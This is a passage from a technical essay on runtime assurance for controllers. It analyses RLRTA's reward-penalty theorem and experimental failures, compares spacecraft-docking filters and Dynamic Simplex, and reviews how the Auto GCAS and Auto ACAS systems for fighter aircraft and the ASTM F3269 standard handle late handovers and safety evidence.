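| Turning with obstacle (3 runs) | 34 to 62 ms, 51–52% | 32 to 76 ms, 76–78% | 179 to 208 ms, 49–54% |
| Aircraft (3 runs) | 373 to 374 ms, 66% | 482 to 530 ms, 65–66% | 639 to 667 ms, 86–89% |
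| Fleet (1 run) | no result | 0.95 ms, 54% | 212 ms, 47% |

The lookahead rules violated safety in 3 of 25 runs, all three in cruise control, while RLRTA had no violations in 13 runs. RLRTA also decided quickly, in 3 to 6 milliseconds, because it only has to evaluate a network.

RLRTA let U act more than ReachRTA did in 9 of the 13 runs. Its advantage over SimRTA is less clear, since it gave U more time in six runs and less in six others. In the turning scenario, RLRTA came closer to a collision than either lookahead rule.

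The −19,000 ms violation may not be worse than the −82 ms one. Time to collision is normally the remaining gap divided by the closing speed, so a car 19 cm inside the forbidden zone and closing at 1 cm/s has a value of −19,000 ms, while a car 82 cm inside and closing at 10 m/s has a value of −82 ms. If Miller and colleagues used this formula, a negative value shows that a violation occurred but not how serious it was.

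### Did the failing runs start outside the recoverable set?

Miller and colleagues present the failures as realistic instances of their three-state counterexample. The counterexample applies to a monitor that accepts every state outside B, but by their account cruise control was the only scenario that used a recoverable set instead. By Proposition 1, cruise control should therefore have been the only scenario without failures, as long as its runs started in that set. Yet all the failures occurred in cruise control.

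A start outside the recoverable set would explain the contradiction in variation 2. That variation changed the starting position and speed, but the paper doesn't give the values. RLRTA stayed safe from the same start, so some sequence of choices between U and S avoided a violation. S alone might still have failed, because U can brake harder than S in this scenario.

Suppose the follower has just passed its target point, is closing at 8 m/s and may come at most 5 m closer. If U brakes at a steady 8 m/s², the follower comes 4 m closer. Suppose S brakes at a rate equal to the closing speed plus a quarter of the position error, in metres and seconds. S also starts at 8 m/s² but eases off as the car slows, so the follower comes 5.9 m closer. This start is therefore outside every recoverable set. A monitor that checks the recoverable set ten times a second would keep S in control, and S would violate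 the limit, whereas a rule that let U brake would keep the follower within it.

Variation 3 needs another explanation, because ReachRTA stayed safe there with S in control 81% of the time, which suggests that S could handle the start. SimRTA failed from the same start. It may have missed a dangerous state, since a handful of simulations doesn't cover every state that fits the estimate. Or it may have checked against all states outside B after all, in which case the failure would be the late handover described in the counterexample. The starting values and the accepted set for each run would show which explanation is right.

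The three violations are therefore weak evidence about how often late handovers occur. Miller and colleagues call violations "possible but rare" and, in the same paragraph, say it is common to find scenarios where the lookahead rules fail. Both could be true if failures are easy to construct but seldom arise by chance. Miller and colleagues built the scenarios so that the follower would track the leader closely and at high speed. In a separate test with randomized parameters, ReachRTA had no violations in 100 runs of each scenario. That test didn't include SimRTA, which had two of the three earlier failures.

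RLRTA had no violations in the randomized runs either. With zero failures in 100 independent runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence.

### A penalty that makes the best policy safe

The case for RLRTA also rests on a theorem. Suppose a deterministic plant has n states, every reward lies between 0 and a positive maximum r_max, and γ is the discount factor. Miller and colleagues replace the reward in every unsafe state with a penalty of size

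C = r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)).

They prove that a safe policy exists exactly when the best achievable return with this penalty is at least zero. If one does, any memoryless policy with the best return is safe, and no safe policy earns more of the original reward.

The proof compares the penalty with everything a policy could earn. A safe policy never incurs the penalty, so its return is at least zero. Now take a memoryless policy that enters B for the first time at step k. If its run had repeated a state before then, it would have gone round the same loop forever and never reached B. So k is less than n. All rewards together are worth at most r_max/(1 − γ), and the first penalty alone costs γᵏC. The return is therefore at most

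(r_max / (1 − γ)) × (1 − γᵏ⁻ⁿ),

which is negative because k is less than n. If a safe policy exists, the best return is at least zero, so no unsafe memoryless policy can achieve it. Safe policies earn the same with and without the penalty, so the best of them is also the best for the original reward. ∎

In the original three-state plant, with a reward of 1 for each use of U and γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 103. Using U in q0 earns at most 1.99 before the plant reaches qB, where the penalty is 101 after discounting. Staying in q0 under S is the best policy because it earns 0. In the version where U leads back from q1, the best policy uses U forever and earns 100.

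This second policy relies on U to escape from q1, because the theorem treats U's behaviour as a fixed part of the plant. RLRTA receives only the state, not U's command, so an engineer who installs a new U would have to retrain and retest the network.

The theorem also appears in the conference version of the work, *Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2024). The theorem extends to plants with random transitions, but the penalty must then also be divided by the smallest probability of any path of n steps. If a single transition can have a probability of one in ten, this can multiply the penalty by ten once for every state.

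### How large the penalty gets

Even without randomness, the formula is impractical for a plant of realistic size. The experiments used γ = 0.995 and a reward of 1 for each use of U. The table gives the resulting penalty for different values of n.

| n | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 150 | about 424 |
| 400 | about 1,485 |
| 10,000 | about 10²⁴ |
| 1,000,000 | about 10²¹⁷⁹ |

Cruise control has 10,000 states even with only ten values per variable. Ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so adding a reward of 1 to a sum of 10²⁴ leaves the sum unchanged, and training could not favour U. Beyond about 140,000 states, the penalty exceeds the largest number this arithmetic can represent.

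Miller and colleagues instead replace n with the length of a training episode, which was 150 steps for cruise control and 400 for the other scenarios. The same proof then works for a single episode. The penalty for a violation exceeds the total reward available in an episode, so if any policy can avoid B for the whole episode, the best policy for that episode does too.

But training does not penalize violations that occur after an episode's 400 steps. If an episode ends with the follower closing so fast that neither controller can prevent a collision, the policy still receives the full reward for having used U and no penalty. The guarantee for the best policy therefore covers only a finite horizon, like the guarantees of the lookahead rules it is meant to improve on. This may matter little in practice, because the network does not observe the time step and similar states occur early in other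 episodes, where the collision would be penalized.

### The trained network is not the best policy

The theorem applies to the policy with the best return, but training may not find it. In the turning scenario, a network with 512 units in each layer didn't reach a safe policy, so Miller and colleagues doubled its size. They also evaluated the network after each of 20 rounds of training and chose the best-performing version from those that had been safe. They needed this selection because the penalty alone didn't ensure safety.

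RLRTA let U act less than ReachRTA did in the obstacle and fleet scenarios, and Miller and colleagues conclude that it was safe there but not optimal. By the proof, a memoryless policy is safe if its return with the full penalty is at least zero, even if it isn't optimal. But in a deterministic plant, computing that return means following the run until it repeats a state, which would reveal any violation directly, so the theorem doesn't make a trained network easier to check.

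Rare failures are also hard to detect from average returns. Suppose a policy earns about 173 by using U at every step of a 400-step episode, but enters B from one in a thousand starting states. With a penalty of 1,485, these failures lower the average return by less than 2, which ordinary variation between test runs could easily hide.

*Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the result depends on the learning algorithm. It required followers to reach a target region as well as stay safe, and applied the same penalty for failing at either. The best policy found with proximal policy optimization, the algorithm behind RLRTA, met all requirements in every test episode of three scenarios. Another common algorithm, soft actor-critic, did as well in two of them. In the third, which had two followers, its policy used U at every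 step and never sent the aircraft to the target, so it never met the requirements. This was a failure to reach the target, not to avoid collisions, but it shows that training can miss a good policy even when the penalty is the same.

Zeitler and colleagues could also compare their policies with the optimum in one task, moving a satellite between orbits, because theory gives the minimum thrust. Their best policy used 57% more energy than the minimum. With another satellite in the way, which should have made the task harder, the best policy used only 37% more. They attribute the difference to variation between training runs.

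### Docking a spacecraft

*Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues, 2021) compares the drawbacks of filters that all keep a spacecraft safe. In its simulations, a 12 kg spacecraft approaches another from 9.85 km away. The approaching spacecraft may not exceed 10 m/s along any axis, and its speed limit falls as it gets closer, from about 4.3 m/s at 1 km to 0.2 m/s at contact. Without a filter, U flew the spacecraft straight at the target and broke the limits.

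The four filters differ in how they check safety and how they intervene. An explicit filter uses a formula for the safe set, while an implicit one simulates the backup controller. A switching filter replaces U's command, while an optimization filter changes it as little as possible while limiting how fast the spacecraft may approach the edge of the safe set. The table gives the average computing time relative to the fastest filter.

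| | Switching | Optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit safe set | 1 | 3.25 |
| Simulated backup | 11.31 | 13.33 |

All four filters kept the spacecraft within its limits. The filter that combined switching with a simulated backup alternated rapidly between the controllers, an effect called chattering. The optimization filters intervened more smoothly.

The simulated backup steered towards an elliptical orbit around the other craft, which would be a proper backup set. But the simulation covered only five seconds. The thrusters can change the speed along each axis by about 0.4 m/s in that time, and stopping from 10 m/s takes two minutes. The check usually ended long before the spacecraft could reach the orbit, so it lacked the end condition that makes such a filter safe.

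The missing end condition caused no violation here, probably because the task has no states in which a violation is inevitable. Dunlap and colleagues prove that from every state within the limits, some thrust keeps the spacecraft within them. Their condition for the distance-dependent limit leaves out the spacecraft's mass, but the conclusion holds with the mass included. A spacecraft moving along one axis at 10 m/s needs at most about 0.05 m/s² of braking to stay under the falling speed limit, and its thrusters provide 0.083 m/s². A car in front of a wall is a harder test because it can reach inevitable collision states.

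### Learning when to hand control back

Chattering raises the question of when U should regain control. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, 2020) describes the switch as a balance between safety and efficiency, because a recovery controller is safe but will probably disrupt the task.

*Dynamic Simplex* (Luo, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2023) uses different methods for the two switching directions. To decide whether S should take over, the monitor uses a neural network, trained on 164 hours of simulated driving, to estimate each controller's average speed and likelihood of collision. It scores each controller by subtracting the collision likelihood from the normalized speed, then picks the one with the higher score.

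The monitor decides whether to return control to U by running 500 simulations of how weather, traffic and sensor faults might develop over the next three stretches of road. It subtracts a penalty for frequent switching and never returns control at intersections, roundabouts or lane changes. It has time for this slower search because S is already controlling the car.

They tested the design in CARLA, a driving simulator. U drove from camera images, and S was the simulator's autopilot. Each arrangement drove each of four tracks 30 times. The table gives the number of runs, out of 120, in which the car didn't finish the track.

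| Arrangement | Cameras working | Centre camera blocked during the run |
|---|---|---|
| U alone | 32 | 72 |
| S alone | 30 | 30 |
| Switching to S only | 31 | 31 |
| Switching both ways by score | 3 | 33 |
| Switching both ways with the search | 1 | 6 |

The new design failed least often and was faster than S. On the third track, its median time was 362 seconds, compared with 607 for S and 291 for U. When the cameras worked, it returned control to U less often than the version that used the score in both directions.

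S alone failed in all 30 runs on the second track and never failed elsewhere. It can't serve as the kind of backup the safety proofs require, because no recoverable set contains the start of that track. With working cameras, the new design finished all 30 runs there, and the autopilot's record suggests that U made the difference. With the camera blocked, the new design failed six times, all on the second track.

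The score also doesn't ensure safety, because higher speed can offset a higher likelihood of collision. Suppose U has a normalized speed of 0.9 and a collision likelihood of 0.3, while S has 0.5 and 0.1. U scores 0.6 and S scores 0.4, so U stays in control although it is three times as likely to crash. Luo and colleagues assume that, for real use, an engineer will add a verified condition for switching to S. Their search could still decide when to switch back to U.

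### Training U with the filter in place

An engineer can keep the filter fixed and train U to work well with it, instead of training the switching rule. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues) proves that a sufficiently permissive filter doesn't limit U's performance, which had been a concern among researchers.

The result concerns a perfect filter, which replaces an action only if that action could take the plant out of the viability kernel. The replacement keeps the plant inside. U trains with the filter treated as part of the environment. If the plant starts training inside the kernel, it never leaves, whatever actions U proposes.

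To see why the filter costs nothing in the long run, compare training with the filter to choosing directly among safe policies. Whatever U proposes, the filter executes only safe actions, so the filtered system behaves like some safe policy and earns the same reward. Conversely, a safe policy proposes only actions that the filter leaves unchanged, so it earns the same with the filter as without it. The best achievable return is therefore the same in both cases. ∎

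The filter must be a fixed function of the state and the proposed action, so that U trains in an environment whose rules don't change. A monitor that stores a plan meets this condition only if the plan counts as part of the state. If the filter protects only a smaller recoverable set, the same argument shows that U can do as well as the best policy that stays in that set, so a needlessly small set can still reduce performance.

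U's raw output may still be dangerous after training. If U commands full acceleration near a wall and the filter always brakes instead, U receives the reward for braking, so training does not discourage the command. If an engineer then removed the filter because U had never crashed, U could crash immediately. The theorem therefore requires the same filter during training and use.

For their experiments, Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car either to reach a goal between pillars or to drive quickly around a circle inside four walls. A perfect filter is too hard to compute for this car, which has more than 40 observation variables, so they trained a backup controller and a network that estimates whether a state is safe. They then built two filters from these parts:

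- The value-based filter relies on the network's estimate.
- The rollout-based filter works like Hobbs and colleagues' simulation-based filter, with a safe stop as the end condition.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in five training runs of each task, about 1.25 million steps in total. The value-based filter had some, though fewer than each of two methods that trained without a filter. With either filter, U earned at least as much reward as with those methods. On the circle, U learned faster and earned more with the rollout-based filter, probably because it prevented attempts that would have ended at the wall.

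Both filters used the same trained backup controller, so the comparison isolates the effect of the check. The learned backup was good enough as long as a simulation confirmed that it would stop the car. However, the test drove the car in the same simulator that the check used, so the simulated stop had no model error, and the walls and pillars did not move.

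## How do aircraft systems and standards deal with the gap?

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. U is the human pilot, who may be unconscious, disoriented or absorbed in a target. S is an autopilot with a single manoeuvre, rolling the wings level and then pulling up at 5g. The US Air Force introduced the system on its F-16s in late 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the manufacturer's account, reports more than 600 equipped aircraft.

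In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9g. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit called "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor shouted over the radio, but the student could not respond. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

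### Why Auto GCAS predicts the pull-up

Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow under the recovery maneuver S, and takes over when that path would come within a safety buffer of the stored terrain. Until then, the pilot keeps control. Predicting the pilot's path a fixed number of seconds ahead would work badly, because the height needed to pull up depends heavily on the dive angle.

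Suppose an aircraft dives at angle γ with its wings level and a constant speed V, then pulls up at n times gravity. When its path points down at angle θ, the path turns upwards at a rate of g(n − cos θ)/V, and the aircraft sinks at V sin θ. Dividing the second rate by the first and integrating from level flight to γ gives the height lost:

(V²/g) · ln((n − cos γ)/(n − 1)).

For V = 200 m/s and n = 5, the formula gives these values:

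| Dive angle | Height lost in the pull-up | Time to impact from that height if nobody pulls up |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 15 m | 0.4 s |
| 45° | 288 m | 2.0 s |
| 60° | 480 m | 2.8 s |

A monitor that simulated the dive two seconds ahead would take control at 346 m above the ground in the 60° dive, too late to prevent a crash. A horizon of 2.8 seconds would be just long enough, but in the 10° dive the monitor would then take control at 97 m, although the pull-up needs only 15 m. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would not tolerate such early interventions.

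To find out what pilots do accept, researchers in 1995 asked them to fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. The pilots started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, then rated its timing and their anxiety. Hobbs and colleagues report the resulting criterion, which uses the "time available", or how long a recovery can be delayed before it would just scrape the ground. An activation counts as nuisance-free if the time available is less than 1.5 seconds, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

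This criterion rules out a fixed horizon along the pilot's path. In the 10° dive, the horizon can be at most 1.9 seconds, or the monitor will act with more than 1.5 seconds available. In the 45° dive, it must be at least 2.0 seconds. A monitor that predicts the pull-up can meet both limits, since at any dive angle it can act just before recovery becomes impossible.

Every margin for error also has to fit within the 1.5 seconds. In the 45° dive, the system may act anywhere between 500 m and 288 m above the ground, and a 50 m buffer takes only 0.35 seconds. In the 10° dive, the same buffer takes 1.4 seconds, leaving almost no time for delays. This may be why pilots can choose between a "norm" setting, with buffers that suit most flights, and a "min" setting, which has smaller buffers for low-level flying and gives less protection.

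Hobbs and colleagues list no requirement that the recovery end in a backup set. The system hands control back as soon as the aircraft will clear the terrain threat. An aircraft that clears one ridge in a narrow valley could, in principle, be too slow to climb over the next. Using a single manoeuvre also limits the recoverable set, because near a high cliff a turn might work where a pull-up doesn't. Experimental versions for small drones, cargo aircraft and other less agile aircraft evaluate three or more manoeuvres. A popular approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre is still available, then fly it just before it is too late.

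### Do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked avoiding harm first among its requirements, avoiding interference second and preventing collisions last. To avoid doing harm, the system must not act during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation system, for example, it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. To avoid interfering, it must not act during landings, and the pilot can switch it off or interrupt a recovery.

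Each exception leaves the aircraft without a backup, so no proof can cover the whole flight. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless report that the ranking was critical to the system's acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up", a recovery when no collision is imminent, would probably make pilots turn the system off.

In *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft*, Turner, Lehmann and colleagues (2012) defend the same ranking for a related system. They prefer partial protection that pilots will use over complete protection that pilots will reject. Suppose one system prevents 90% of collisions and pilots always leave it on, while another can prevent all of them but is so intrusive that pilots switch it off on one flight in five. If every flight is equally dangerous, the second system prevents only 80% of collisions.

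### Does the air-collision system simulate the pilots?

The related Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS) prevents fighters from hitting each other in mock combat. Miller and colleagues, citing a 2013 paper by Wadley and others, name it as an example of the popular rule, in which the monitor simulates U. Hobbs and colleagues instead describe a choice among nine avoidance manoeuvres. The descriptions disagree even though Kerianne Hobbs co-wrote both of them, as well as the 2013 paper.

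Turner and colleagues' account of the system, which Wadley co-wrote a year before his own paper, supports the second description. Each aircraft predicts its path over the next 4.5 seconds "for an automated maneuver". Seven of the nine manoeuvres roll the aircraft by a set angle and pull 5g, and an eighth pushes the nose down. Each aircraft considers three at a time and shares the predicted paths by radio, so four aircraft may have to compare 81 combinations. Each aircraft computes a cone around its best path to allow for prediction errors. When two cones touch, both aircraft start their manoeuvres.

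Miller and colleagues' example is therefore very probably wrong, but two features of the design could explain the confusion. The ninth manoeuvre, "maintain", holds the bank angle and g-loading the pilot had at activation, so its prediction is also a forecast of what the pilot is doing. When another aircraft doesn't share its plans, the system extrapolates that aircraft's current motion, which amounts to simulating an untrusted pilot.

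Late activation matters even more for avoiding other aircraft than for avoiding the ground. Training rules typically keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart, and pilots practise right up to that limit. To avoid interrupting permitted flying, Auto ACAS has to act so late that the aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other, but early enough that they don't collide. Two aircraft meeting head-on can open a gap of 500 feet in about 1.8 seconds if they accelerate sideways in opposite directions at 5g each, not counting the time to roll.

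Auto ACAS predicts S, but this doesn't guarantee safety for all time. A manoeuvre stops once the aircraft are separating sufficiently, or after 4.5 seconds at the latest, and the system is inactive in close formation. Its final safety check also reverses the usual response to a failed test. If the cones already overlap instead of just touching, the system requests no manoeuvre, because the aircraft may have chosen a bad combination. If a radio dropout hides the moment when the cones touch, the pilots may get no help. This behaviour follows from putting "do no harm" first, but it rules out a proof that S always takes over in time.

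### The record of Auto GCAS

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with 12 saves, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. This count is probably some years old, since its account describes an installation planned for 2020 as still to come. But in December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli branch repeated the figures as a minimum while announcing that Israel will install the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and another article from the laboratory gives 10 and 11. The totals probably differ because they date from different years.

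Calling an incident a save requires a judgment about what would have happened without the system. In the Arizona case, the student pilot was unconscious when the system acted, so a crash without it was very likely. The student then woke up during the recovery and contributed to it by pulling harder. The evidence would be weaker if an alert pilot had been about to pull up anyway.

Crashes are harder to attribute to Auto GCAS. In the F-16 crash of 4 April 2018, the pilot lost consciousness during a display manoeuvre and died on impact. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Facts and Statement of Opinion* gives the loss of consciousness as the cause, and the pilot's reduced tolerance to g-forces and less effective straining manoeuvre as contributing factors. That finding doesn't show whether Auto GCAS was fitted, switched on or able to help, so the crash can't count as a failure of the system without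 further evidence. The aircraft hit the ground 57 degrees nose-down and banked 89 degrees to the left. Recovering from that attitude takes extra height because the aircraft has to roll almost a quarter-turn before pulling up.

Other crashes involved aircraft that didn't have the system. In October 2024, a US Navy EA-18G flew into terrain near Mount Rainier, killing both crew members, as Aviation Week reports. The closely related Super Hornet already warns its pilots about terrain, but a warning only helps if the pilot can respond. In its budget request for 2026, the Navy called Auto GCAS an improvement that could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). Aviation Week reports that the Navy is now going ahead with installing it on both the Super Hornet and the EA-18G.

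Taiwan was still waiting for the Auto GCAS upgrade when one of its F-16Vs crashed into the sea in January 2026. It then asked the US Air Force to speed up the work, and the Americans released new flight-control software for testing in July, according to *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. Whether Auto GCAS would have saved this aircraft depends on the cause of the crash.

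### The case for accepting a rule without a proof

Practitioners can argue that pilots die while a system is held back for a proof. Lockheed Martin cites Air Force statistics that attribute 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009), published five years before the system entered service, counted five deaths and seven accidents since the project began that it could have prevented. Neither an unproved end condition nor an off switch would have been a good reason to withhold the system from those pilots. The realistic alternative was a warning, which cannot help a pilot who has passed out.

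This argument supports the claim that the system greatly reduces deaths, which is much easier to collect evidence for than the claim that it never fails. Suppose a fleet used to lose two aircraft a year to ground collisions, then lost four in the ten years after installation instead of the expected twenty. If the amount and type of flying stayed the same, and chance accounts for the remaining variation, the reduction is at least 54% at 95% confidence.

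Statistics can't establish failure rates as low as civil aviation demands. To show with the same confidence that failures occur less than once in a billion flight hours, a fleet would need to fly about three billion hours without a failure. That would take 600 aircraft, each flying 250 hours a year, 20,000 years.

A list of saves isn't enough to support even the weaker claim, because it leaves out the failures. Even if no equipped aircraft had hit the ground since 2014, twelve successes in twelve emergencies would still be compatible with a system that fails in 22% of emergencies. The Air Force Research Laboratory's claim that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these deaths therefore needs other support.

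According to Air Combat Command, the Air Force command responsible for its fighters, testing that ended in 2010 covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If the trials were independent, the failure rate in similar dives is below about 0.2% at 95% confidence. But this figure applies only to the conditions tested, so the system could still fail every time an aircraft dives towards a ridge missing from the terrain map.

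Turner and colleagues planned tests for both missed collisions and false alarms. The plan was to test for missed collisions by flying a real aircraft against a simulated one, so that a late manoeuvre would harm nobody. For false alarms, the software would run during ordinary training without being able to take control, and engineers would check afterwards whether it would have interfered. The training flights would also provide data from situations that no test engineer had thought of.

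Once the system is in service, the evidence has to include every activation, false or justified, every ground collision of an equipped aircraft, and all hours flown, including those with the system switched off. Those hours matter because pilots may turn the system off for the most dangerous kind of flying. Auto GCAS records data about each activation, which supplies part of this evidence. Investigators could also use the data to compute how much height each recovery had to spare. Many recoveries with almost no margin would be a warning long before the first crash.

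### A standard for complex functions

Civil aviation normally relies on design-time assurance, in which engineers assess what would happen if each component failed and develop that component to a standard that matches the risk. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the standards organization ASTM, offers runtime assurance as an alternative for functions that are too complex for this process or were not developed to aerospace standards. ASTM's committee on unmanned aircraft wrote the document, known as F3269. The first edition dates from 2017, and the current one is F3269-21.

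Runtime assurance requires proof about the parts around the complex function instead of the function itself, and testing those parts separately can miss a late handover like the one in Miller and colleagues' three-state plant. An applicant therefore has to show that S can recover from every state in which the monitor might switch to it, allowing for the time needed to sense, compute, switch and move the control surfaces. In the 45° dive, the aircraft loses 14 m of height every tenth of a second.

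Aviation authorities still decide whether an aircraft may fly, even when ASTM has approved the method it uses. Engineers have already applied runtime assurance to learned components in aircraft. Miller and colleagues mention learning-based taxiing and a neural network for collision avoidance that has been flight-tested.

Auto GCAS's record doesn't transfer directly to learned controllers. Trained pilots rarely fly into danger, so they rarely test the monitor. Suppose the system misses 2% of dangerous dives, and pilots enter one every 100,000 hours. That leads to one crash every five million hours. If a learned controller enters a dangerous dive every 100 hours, the same system would allow a crash every 5,000 hours. The controller might also enter kinds of dives that human pilots never do, and there is no evidence that the 2% figure holds for those. A proof that covers every command in U would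 still be valid for the new controller, but the statistical evidence would have to be collected again.
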